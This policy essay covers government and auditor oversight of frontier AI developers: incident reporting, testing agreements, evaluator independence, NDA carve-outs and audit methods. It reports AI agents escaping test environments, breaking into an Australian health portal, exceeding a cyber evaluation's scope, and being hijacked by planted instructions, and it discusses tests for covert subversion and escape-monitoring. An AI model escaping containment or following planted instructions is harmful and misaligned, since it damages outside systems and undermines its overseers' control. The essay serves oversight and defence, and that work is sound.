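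In October 2026, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, citing Euronews, reported that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Both had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

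Some lawyers think the Act does not apply to these cases, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether an accidental escape from a simulated network counts as such testing. If the lawyers are right, the regulator with the strongest powers cannot use those powers before release, when some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

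### The agreements with CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI and UK AISI get most of their information by testing models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026 and that the two older agreements had been renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the original agreements promised access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

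Officials with access to a model can investigate their own questions, while a document covers only those the company chose to investigate. They can make more attempts at an attack, change the method or give the model better tools. They may also find something that nobody at the company was looking for.

How much testers find depends on which version of the model they receive. Testing the ordinary product, with its filters on, shows what a member of the public could get out of it. Testing a version with the safeguards removed shows what a thief might get from stolen weights. To find out why a safeguard fails, testers also need to know how it works. Even full access to the model doesn't replace the company's records on past incidents and security.

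CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this work and the product as it stood in mid-2025. CAISI had early access, which helped it learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It at first believed that attackers could not use the flaws because other protections would block them.

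The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let an attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them. A report written at the earlier stage could truthfully have called both flaws unexploitable. The success rate is a rough figure from OpenAI's own account, which doesn't give the number of attempts. The rate doesn't cover later versions.

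UK AISI had deeper access for its work on safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025 OpenAI gave it prototypes of those safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off selected protections so that the testers could examine the others separately. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end it considered the safeguards substantially stronger. This is good for the public, but UK AISI's testers are not ideal people to certify the safeguards after spending months helping to improve them.

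Giving officials access to models also carries a risk that sharing documents does not, because a model can exceed the limits of a test. On 3 August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had in some cases gone beyond the permitted scope of a cyber evaluation that began on 25 July. UK AISI ran the evaluation, so OpenAI needed it to report the incident. An access agreement should therefore set deadlines for officials and developers to report incidents to each other.

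Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model or act on a finding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observed in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. This lack of authority did not matter in the ChatGPT Agent case, because OpenAI had good reason to fix the flaws, but it would matter if a finding called for postponing a profitable release.

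### The June 2026 order on review before release

The executive order of June 2026 added a second federal channel, centred on the security agencies. Under the order, the government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. This period ends at the model's planned release to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so the public release may come later. The government also helps choose those partners. The order, as published in the Federal Register, includes no comparable process for models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

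The order's closing provisions say that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a separate contract or another law.

The order also rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance, but the government has shown that it can stop a release by other means. KQ2, a local news site, reported in August that the Commerce Department had used an export control ban to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, over concerns that users could get round the safeguards. The White House also asked OpenAI to release its most advanced model only to government-approved partners. Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the Anthropic shutdown lasted 19 days and OpenAI's restricted rollout lasted two weeks.

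These episodes give developers a reason to share less, because a test result that a developer sends voluntarily could become the grounds for taking its product off the market. But a company that refuses to take part may expect worse treatment. De Mooy suspects that developers cooperate because resisting would probably hurt them more.

| Channel | Recipient | Content | Deadline | Confidentiality | Power to check |
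| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk. Summaries every three months | Exempt from public-records law. Need-to-know access to summaries | None in the act. Penalties up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, plus owners and contacts | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk. Summaries every three months | Exempt from public-records law, with doubtful wording for summaries | No inspections, but can require more reports. Penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |
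| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Serious incidents, model reports, notice of large models | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the Code | Protects trade secrets. Officials delete data they no longer need | Can demand documents, test models, restrict sales and impose fines |
| CAISI agreements | CAISSI, in the Commerce Department | Access to models before and after release | None in law | Terms not public | Can test what the company provides |
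| UK AISI agreements | UK AISI | Access to models and safeguards | None in law | Depends on the agreement | Can test what the company provides |
| US executive order | Group of agencies in which the NSA sets the threshold | Access to models with advanced cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Terms not public | Can test with the company's consent |

### The Australian breach

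None of these channels would clearly have brought Australia earlier news of the OpenAI agent's intrusion into its health statistics portal in June 2026. The breach did not meet the definition of an incident that California's law shares with New York's, which was not yet in force. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent evaded the portal's blocks, not OpenAI's own monitoring. The European Code's category for cybersecurity breaches might have covered it, but the report would have gone to Brussels. Every channel in the table connects a developer with a government that regulates it or tests its models, and none requires the developer to warn the owner of a system that its agent broke into.

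A deadline would also have removed only part of the delay. OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the breach, but it didn't notice the breach until August, so at least 44 of those days had passed before any reporting deadline could have started to run. It then took between 10 and 40 days to send the email, depending on when in August it noticed. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened that period, but California's 15-day deadline might not have if OpenAI noticed late in the month.

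To shorten the first and longest part of the delay, someone has to search the agents' logs sooner. A government could require developers to do this, but it would have trouble telling from their reports whether they had searched the logs well.

### CAISSI's independence

In Australia the company was slow to send information, while in the United States the doubts concern what happens after the government receives it. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that, days after Trump signed the June order, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented the order. They also told CAISI to remove its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CNN reported that for a time CAISI could not even meet with other agencies.

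Officials may have had security reasons for withholding the assessments, which describe what models can do. A security reason for removing the announcement is harder to find, since it listed the companies that had agreed to testing and had already been public for weeks. Removing it did not cancel the agreements, but it left outsiders with less official evidence of who had promised what.

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre, by then called CAISSI, to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information, says the White House explained the move by saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had been difficult. The account of informal reporting that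 emerged in November came from two former officials, whom AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited anonymously.

There is a case for bringing the centre closer to the White House. It has had no permanent director for months, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Supporters told AP the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre has also never had a court's independence, since it answers to a commerce secretary whom the president appoints.

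The critics in AP's report fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, though AP gives no example of this happening. The informality is still a problem, because an informal request to soften a conclusion may leave no record, while a request from a formal superior usually leaves one that Congress or an inspector general can later demand.

Informal reporting also leaves companies unsure how far their confidentiality terms with a Commerce Department centre reach. If a White House adviser hears a result in conversation, the companies can't easily tell whether those terms bind the adviser, or whether the adviser also has a say in federal contracts. They could reduce the problem with agreements that name the offices allowed to receive results and require the centre to record every disclosure to anyone else.

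### The dispute over the secret framework

The administration has also kept secret the framework for reviewing models under the June order. In August, Semafor partly defended this secrecy. It argued that the review mainly gives the government a head start on what is coming, which could help it attack foreign networks as well as defend American ones, and that any government would want to keep such work private. Semafor also doubted that there is much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe.

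De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and that some of the tests should be secret, but she objects that the rules are secret too. For decades, export controls have used published thresholds, such as encryption key length, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She wants the same division for AI models, so that a developer can predict before a training run ends whether its model will need review.

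She would also have the government publish a time limit for the review, the criteria for choosing the organisations that get early access (about 100 by August), an appeals process, and yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and how long the reviews took. Once the limit passed, the developer could release the model unless officials used a specific legal power to stop it.

Semafor's argument supports secrecy about test questions and results, but it does little to justify hiding a deadline or an appeal procedure. Semafor concedes that keeping the whole process secret does not inspire confidence. If the methods are so immature, outside researchers could help improve them.

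De Mooy's proposals also have problems. A published threshold is easier to game. Automatic release after 30 days would reward a company for answering questions slowly, unless the count paused while officials waited for its answers. With so few frontier developers, even anonymous statistics might reveal whose model officials had held back, although customers tend to notice a late release anyway. The public rules therefore need careful drafting, but currently an outsider cannot tell whether officials rejected a model for a good reason, approved one for a bad reason or missed their own deadline.

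### When the government is also a customer

Three days after signing the June order, Trump issued a national security memorandum that directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The government therefore reviews these models for danger while it seeks to use them. An official who spies on foreign governments may read a warning about a model's danger to hospital networks as evidence that the model would be useful.

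This can distort decisions on both sides. An agency that wants a model may treat its faults leniently, or prefer that others wait longer for it. A company may overstate a capability to win a contract, or understate it to avoid a restriction. State laws won't solve this problem, because California and New York both exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

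The government could reduce the conflict by separating the people who test models from those who buy or use them. CAISI's place in a civilian department provided some of that separation. CNN reported that some officials wanted the testing to go through the NSA, while others replied that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. The NSA spies on foreign networks, so if it ran the tests as well as setting the threshold, it would be judging the results while also having a use for the most dangerous models.

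## Appointing an outside auditor and writing the non-disclosure agreement

Outside auditors can have conflicts of interest too. An agency may want to use the model it is testing, while an auditor may want to keep the developer as a client. The wording of the auditor's NDA largely determines whether officials hear what the auditor found. The two sides settle these matters before the work starts, when the company has most of the bargaining power because it can refuse access.

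### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

So far the companies have done the choosing. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each picked their own embedded evaluators, on-site auditors who stay for weeks or months with access to internal systems. OpenAI chose four research groups that test AI models for safety: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the team. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

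A company has good reason to vet auditors, since a spy could pose as one. But if it can reject people without explanation, it can also reject an auditor who asked difficult questions on an earlier visit. The contract could let the company reject people only on security grounds, stated in writing, and let the auditor publish the number of rejections. Governments could also share in the choice, for instance by picking one of three qualified auditors that the company proposes. The European Commission can already appoint its own experts to evaluate a model.

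Payment is a separate problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. Some assessors decline payment. This policy helps, but an assessor who is paid in full for a harsh report may still lose the next contract.

METR avoids this by taking no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. But critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends this criticism to most of the field, because billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities,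 the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move between all three. He applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He compares the arrangement to oil companies whose owners fund a charity that funds the inspectors.

Bak-Coleman cites grants and career histories but doesn't identify a case where these ties changed a finding. He says his concern is the structure and whether the public can trust it. That concern is fair but hard to act on, because most people who understand frontier models have worked at or near the companies. Funding is easier to change, and Anthropic itself says that evaluators' funding should in the long term come from pooled or government sources. New York already charges large developers for the running costs of its AI office, and a similar levy could pay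 auditors through a body that the developers don't control.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking models to expose their flaws, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

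The two companies were already business partners. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help companies use its model Claude, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, it would damage a product that its parent company helps to sell.

On the day of the appointment, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its first condition is that evaluators be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant commercial business with them, or pay them according to their findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that the joint business group is hard to reconcile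 with the requirement on other commercial business. A partnership of that size very likely counts as significant.

More than 100 people signed the letter at first, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Some of the signers lead or work for evaluation groups that could compete with Accenture for this work, so they could benefit from a rule that would exclude it. The rule is still sensible. Since 2002, US law has barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, for much the same reason.

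Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses and governments use AI will help it evaluate the models. Anthropic said it paid Accenture directly because the work was urgent and important. It also acknowledged that nobody had yet settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should see and report, and it promised to appoint other evaluators. By October, METR had started work inside Anthropic, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing part of a risk report.

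A month after the appointment, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the company's own test of independence, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could plausibly pass, because it is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner. But it would still have a conflict of interest, because the managers who run the joint business group have sales to protect.

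Anthropic could reduce the conflict of interest without cancelling the appointment. Faculty could report to people at Accenture who have no role in selling Claude, and set its staff's pay without regard to those sales. The two companies could publish how much business they do together. Most usefully, an evaluator with no commercial ties could repeat a sample of Faculty's tests, which would show whether Faculty tends to be lenient. Until then, a government that receives a Faculty report should treat the work as competent but keep in mind that Faculty has a stake in the findings.

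OpenAI may have a different kind of conflict of interest. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The letter's ban on ownership would not cover an evaluator that a developer only hopes to buy. An appointment contract could cover this case by barring takeover talks during the work and for a year afterwards.

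### Whether auditors may work for rivals

Companies worry that an auditor will carry their secrets to a competitor. Reuters reported in October 2026, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

A ban on working for competing developers is reasonable for individuals, because someone who has spent a month reading one developer's training code can't forget it on arriving at the next. Applied to whole organisations, it would do more harm than good, because an auditor with only one client has a strong financial reason not to offend that client. It would also prevent comparisons between developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta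 and OpenAI, and a government would learn much less from four reports by four auditors with different methods.

Anthropic's agreement with Accenture allows work for competitors, and according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers. A contract could require a separate team for each developer and bar each person from moving to a rival's team for, say, six months. The auditor's senior staff could then compare conclusions across companies without reading any company's code.

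### What OpenAI's contracts say

OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers in November 2025. It calls the excerpts illustrative, so the full contracts may contain exceptions not shown. The parties have different names in different excerpts, which suggests the text comes from at least two agreements.

The agreement defines confidential information very broadly, as anything about OpenAI's business, products, customers, technology or research that the tester learns through the work. The definition also covers the results and reports the tester creates, and the terms of the agreement itself. Information is exempt if it was already public, or if the tester already had it or received it from someone entitled to pass it on.

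The next clause lets testers use their work for research and publication only if the use is not commercial, reveals no confidential information without advance permission, and has OpenAI's written approval before any "publication or disclosure". Because the clause covers disclosure, a tester would need approval even to email a government official about the work. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy review could allow it to contest a tester's conclusions as well as the release of confidential information.

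One excerpt limits the duty of confidentiality to two years after the tester receives the information, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Although two years is short for a commercial contract, it is a very long time to keep a warning about an AI model confidential.

The same excerpt permits disclosures "required by law or court order". The tester must first make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure and obtain confidential treatment, and must let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. A subpoena would qualify, but an official's informal question or the tester's belief that the government ought to know would not. The Commerce Department's testing centre has no power to compel answers, so this exception would rarely help it.

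Suppose a tester had signed all these clauses and wanted to alert an official who had not asked.

| What the tester knows | Could it tell the official? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anything OpenAI has already published | Yes | Public information is exempt |
| A test method it developed before the work | Yes | The tester already had it |
| A result from an unreleased model | Only with OpenAI's written approval | The model, its outputs and the tester's results are all confidential |
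| A result from the public version of a model | Unclear | One excerpt exempts such results when they appear in a research publication, but another treats all the tester's results as confidential |
| Something it read in internal records | Not for two years, and longer for a trade secret | The records concern OpenAI's business and technology |
| The clause that stops it from saying more | No | The terms are confidential |

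The last row means that if an official asks a tester why they have gone quiet, the tester cannot say what the contract forbids. OpenAI has since published some of the wording, but an official still cannot tell which version a given tester signed.

### The immunity for reporting suspected crimes

US law overrides part of a non-disclosure agreement. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, at 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), an individual is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, which here includes individual contractors and consultants. An employer can't claim exemplary damages or legal fees from a person it failed to notify.

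The immunity applies only to reports of a suspected violation of law, and many AI dangers don't involve one. Northmere, the invented developer, broke no law by training its model N4 or by testing it on its own simulated water utility. If its auditor told CISA what N4 can do, the auditor would be reporting a danger rather than a violation, so the plain wording of the immunity would not cover the disclosure.

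In other cases, the auditor would have stronger grounds for reporting. The statute doesn't require the company to be the one breaking the law. If a foreign intelligence service copied N4's weights, the theft would be a crime, so the auditor could report it even though California would not require Northmere to do so. If an agent broke into someone else's computers, the auditor could at least suspect an offence, although computer-crime laws usually depend on intent and it is unclear whose intent would count. If Northmere had publicly called the risk from N4 low when its own records showed otherwise, the auditor could report a suspected breach of California's ban on materially misleading statements.

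Even for a suspected violation, the protection has limits. It covers individuals, so the organisation that signed the NDA may not benefit. It covers claims under trade secret law, so a company could try suing for breach of contract instead, though a court might well refuse to enforce a contract that hides a crime. It also covers only disclosures to American officials, so an auditor in San Francisco who wrote to UK AISI or the Australian health department would need some other protection. California's protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers would probably not help either, since they cover the developer's own employees.

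An auditor who finds something dangerous but legal therefore needs the contract to permit them to report it. If they relied on the statute instead, they would have to look for a violation to cite in their warning and get legal advice while the danger continued.

### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. One of the two people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

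Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, it kept the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential material before others read a report, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

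These replies do not really contradict the story. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but a company that decides what is confidential can still remove a great deal from them. Another person, who knew about past dealings, told Reuters that the information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information an evaluator needs to judge risk. The length of a training run and the way a company rewards its model might fall into both categories.

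CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers that Anthropic has set out for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier, which includes SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the third, which includes METR, also get access like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.

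Anthropic said its other partnerships, including the one with Faculty, were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. So Faculty, which has the commercial tie, also seems to have less freedom to publish than METR. A probationary period is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but it would be better to limit a new evaluator's access at first than to grant access and control its conclusions.

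### Apollo's terms with OpenAI

Apollo Research agreed its terms with OpenAI in November 2026 and announced them. As thezvi quotes them, Apollo will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

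| | OpenAI's contract excerpts of 2025 | Apollo's terms with OpenAI | METR's terms with Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before publication | OpenAI must approve in writing | The announcement speaks of redactions, not approval | Anthropic has no veto over findings |
| What the company can remove | Anything confidential, including the tester's own results | Confidential information, including evidence, but not for being unfavourable | Narrowly defined material |
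| Whether the auditor can say so | The excerpts don't mention it | Yes, and it can explain the effect | Yes, and it can question the redaction publicly |

This is a clear improvement on the earlier wording, because a reader of Apollo's reports will at least know that evidence is missing and how much that matters. But the announcement as quoted doesn't say who decides when Apollo thinks a requested redaction is unjustified. If Apollo has to accept the request, the company controls the redactions. The ban on removing text because it is unfavourable will also be hard to enforce, because damaging evidence is often confidential too, and the company can simply cite confidentiality.

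Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell its auditors unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a signed statement that the fact is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and from an engineer's honest mistake. It also gives the company advance notice of what its employees have been saying, which may make employees careful. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that assessors need OpenAI's involvement before talking in substance with employees it has not approved in advance.

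The quoted terms concern publication and do not mention officials. Transluce is under a tighter restriction and cannot publicly share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so a government without its own access would have no way to learn those results. If the full contract lets Transluce tell an agency, the restriction is defensible. Otherwise, OpenAI will be the only party outside Transluce that knows the results for its most advanced models.

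### Clauses that allow reports to government

The evaluators come close to addressing this problem in their open letter. They ask companies to narrow their NDAs and allow "prompt and unfiltered communication" with their boards and "other privileged oversight bodies". A regulator might be such a body, but they don't say so. The draft clauses below are for an agreement between Northmere and its auditor, and a lawyer would need to adapt them to the relevant country's laws.

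The most important is a carve-out, a clause that exempts some disclosures from the NDA:

> Nothing in this agreement, or in any agreement with the Auditor's staff, stops them from telling an office listed in Schedule A about a risk to the public from Northmere's models, systems or security. This applies whether or not the office has asked, and whether or not anyone has broken a law. The Auditor will send Northmere a copy at the same time, unless it reasonably believes that doing so would increase the risk or help someone conceal a breach of the law.

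The first sentence mentions staff because individuals often sign their own confidentiality agreements. The second removes the need for a legal demand or a suspected violation, the two obstacles described above. Schedule A should name offices, such as CISA or the EU's AI Office, and the secure channel each one uses. "The US government" would be too broad, since it would include the Pentagon's purchasing department. For allied governments, the schedule could permit a summary, with details shared only as the home government has agreed. Model weights and customers' data can stay outside the carve-out.

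Northmere might object that its engineers will treat the auditor as an informer, and some probably will. Sending Northmere the auditor's report at the same time as CISA should ease this a little, because the company can correct a mistake before officials act on it. Northmere can also report a danger to CISA itself before the auditor does.

Emergencies need a stricter rule:

> If the Auditor reasonably believes that a model or agent is causing, or may soon cause, death, serious injury or a break-in to another organisation's systems, the Auditor must tell a Schedule A office within 24 hours. The Auditor may also give the organisation at risk any information it needs to protect itself.

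This wording makes reporting a duty rather than a right, so a timid auditor can't decide to wait, and a company has less reason to treat the report as a hostile act. "Reasonably believes" is a deliberately low standard. If the auditor had to prove the danger first, it could spend weeks checking facts, as OpenAI did before it wrote to Australia. The last sentence addresses the gap in warning victims that the Australian breach exposed. An auditor who had found the intrusion in OpenAI's logs could have written to the health department the same day.

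The third clause limits redactions:

> Northmere may remove text from a public report only to protect trade secrets, personal or customer data, security or public safety. It has ten working days to do so and must give a reason for each removal. It may not remove or alter a conclusion, the Auditor's confidence in that conclusion, or an account of what the Auditor could not examine. Schedule A offices receive the full report.

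Northmere could remove the name of the software through which N4 reached the pump controls, because the maker has not fixed the flaw yet. It could not remove the statement that N4 succeeded in 7 of 60 runs. The letter also calls for time-limited redactions, so the contract should require Northmere to restore the name once a fix is out. If the two sides disagree about a removal, a neutral reader bound by the same NDA could decide within a week.

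The ban needs an exception for conclusions that are dangerous to publish. For example, a public statement that an unreleased model can help design a pathogen would show hostile states which model to steal. An agency, not the company, should decide when the exception applies, and any delay in publication should end after a fixed period unless the agency renews it. Agencies can misuse this power too. The administration told CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments in June, and an official who prefers silence might renew a delay indefinitely, so the auditor should be free to say that a delay exists.

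Readers also need to know when something is missing:

> The Auditor may publish this agreement. In any report, the Auditor may say where Northmere removed text, which reason Northmere gave, whether the Auditor agrees with that reason, and how the removal affects the conclusions.

METR already does much of this. Its risk report on four developers opens by stating that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the scope of Anthropic's redactions and whether it agreed with the published reasons for them. But in a pilot review at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, could not independently disclose redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in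 OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. As a result, an official reading the summary of that review could not have known whether to ask for more.

The final clause concerns retaliation:

> Northmere will not sue the Auditor, reduce its access, withhold payment or drop it from later work because of a finding or because of a disclosure that this agreement allows. Northmere will pay the full fee into a separate account before work begins. If Northmere ends the work early, it will send its reasons to the Schedule A offices, and the Auditor may publish those reasons. Northmere will not punish employees for answering the Auditor's questions.

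Advance payment is the easiest part to enforce, and the promise about later work is the hardest, because a company can always say it wanted a fresh perspective. A fixed three-year term would help more than any wording about motives, and funding from a pool would help even more. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. The clause should not protect an auditor who passes training methods to a competitor, and it doesn't, because the agreement does not allow that disclosure.

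Employees need the protection at least as much as the auditor does. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with an outside review of one of its incidents. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. Whether or not that account is accurate, an engineer who remembers the case may hesitate to tell an auditor anything useful. Employees do not sign the auditor's contract and may be unable to enforce it, so Northmere should put the same promise in their employment terms.

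## Examining records on company premises

After signing the contract, an auditor has to check whether the company's claims are true. Companies tend to make claims that are too broad to check against a log file, such as that a model is under control. Much of the auditor's work is therefore turning these claims into narrow questions and obtaining records that could prove the company wrong.

### From a claim to a finding

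Apollo Research, one of the four groups working inside OpenAI, wants to know whether the company's models try to subvert human control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) splits this into four questions: whether training gives models an incentive to do it, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Answering each question requires different records. For example, the rewards a model received in training can show whether training encouraged subversion, but auditors can only tell whether a model attempted it during everyday internal use by reading transcripts of that use.

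An auditor at Northmere, the invented developer whose unreleased model N4 can take over a simulated water utility, could treat the company's claims the same way.

| Northmere's claim | Question for the auditor | Records to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N4 reached the pump controls in 7 of 60 runs | Were there only 60 runs, and why did testers stop 11 of them early? | The run log, computing bills for the test period, transcripts of the 11 runs |
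| Only 12 people can use N4 | Whose accounts have sent N4 a request since 3 December? | Access logs, including accounts that belong to software |
| N4 has never left its test network | Has any run contacted an outside address? | Network logs, monitoring alerts, a sample of transcripts |
| Monitoring would catch an escape attempt | How many staged attempts does it catch? | Monitoring code, past alerts, permission to run tests |

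Before opening the company's records, the auditor should write down what would contradict each of its claims. If the company says that only twelve people had access, for example, a thirteenth person in the log would disprove it. Without such a note, the auditor can easily accept whatever explanation the company offers for an odd entry.

Getting records of the same event from different departments also helps. Testers keep the run log, but the finance department has the computing bills, and someone who deletes an embarrassing run from the log may not think to alter the bill. Northmere should suspend routine deletion of the records on the auditor's list the day it receives the list.

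Next, the two sides agree on the systems, dates and people that the audit covers. The dates matter because companies keep changing their systems. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI was expanding the system during the review, and the reviewers assessed it as it stood on or before 21 July. The agreement should also let the auditor ask for more later, since nobody knows at the outset what the records will show. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a sensible arrangement in which OpenAI decides on each new request, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

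METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. Both researchers were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, according to CNA. These rules make it hard to take secrets off site, but they can also let a company see what its auditors search for. An auditor who suspects one team can ask for the records of five teams so that the request doesn't reveal the suspicion.

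Records only cover what has already happened, so the auditor also has to run tests. At Northmere, the auditor could stage 50 escape attempts of different kinds without warning the staff who watch for alerts, and count how many they notice. Interviews work best after the auditor has read the records and knows what to ask. For example, the auditor could ask the testers why they stopped 11 runs early. A server may have crashed, or the testers may have seen N4 do something that alarmed them.

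The auditor then writes a full private report and lets the company correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues recommend this step, as long as the company can't use it to influence the conclusions. As a safeguard, the company can send its corrections in writing, with evidence, and the auditor can keep the first draft alongside the final version. A regulator who reads both can see whether a correction softened a conclusion. The private report can be much more detailed than the public one. For example, OpenAI received 61 pages from METR and Redwood, while the public got a broad summary.

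Finally, the auditor lists what they could not examine, such as records the company withheld or had already deleted, people who declined to talk, and questions they ran out of time to investigate. Without this list, readers may assume the auditor found no problems with a subject that the report doesn't mention. Brundage and colleagues add that each conclusion should state the conditions under which it holds and should lapse when those conditions change. A finding about version 1127 of N4 would lapse once Northmere retrained the model.

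### How many transcripts to read

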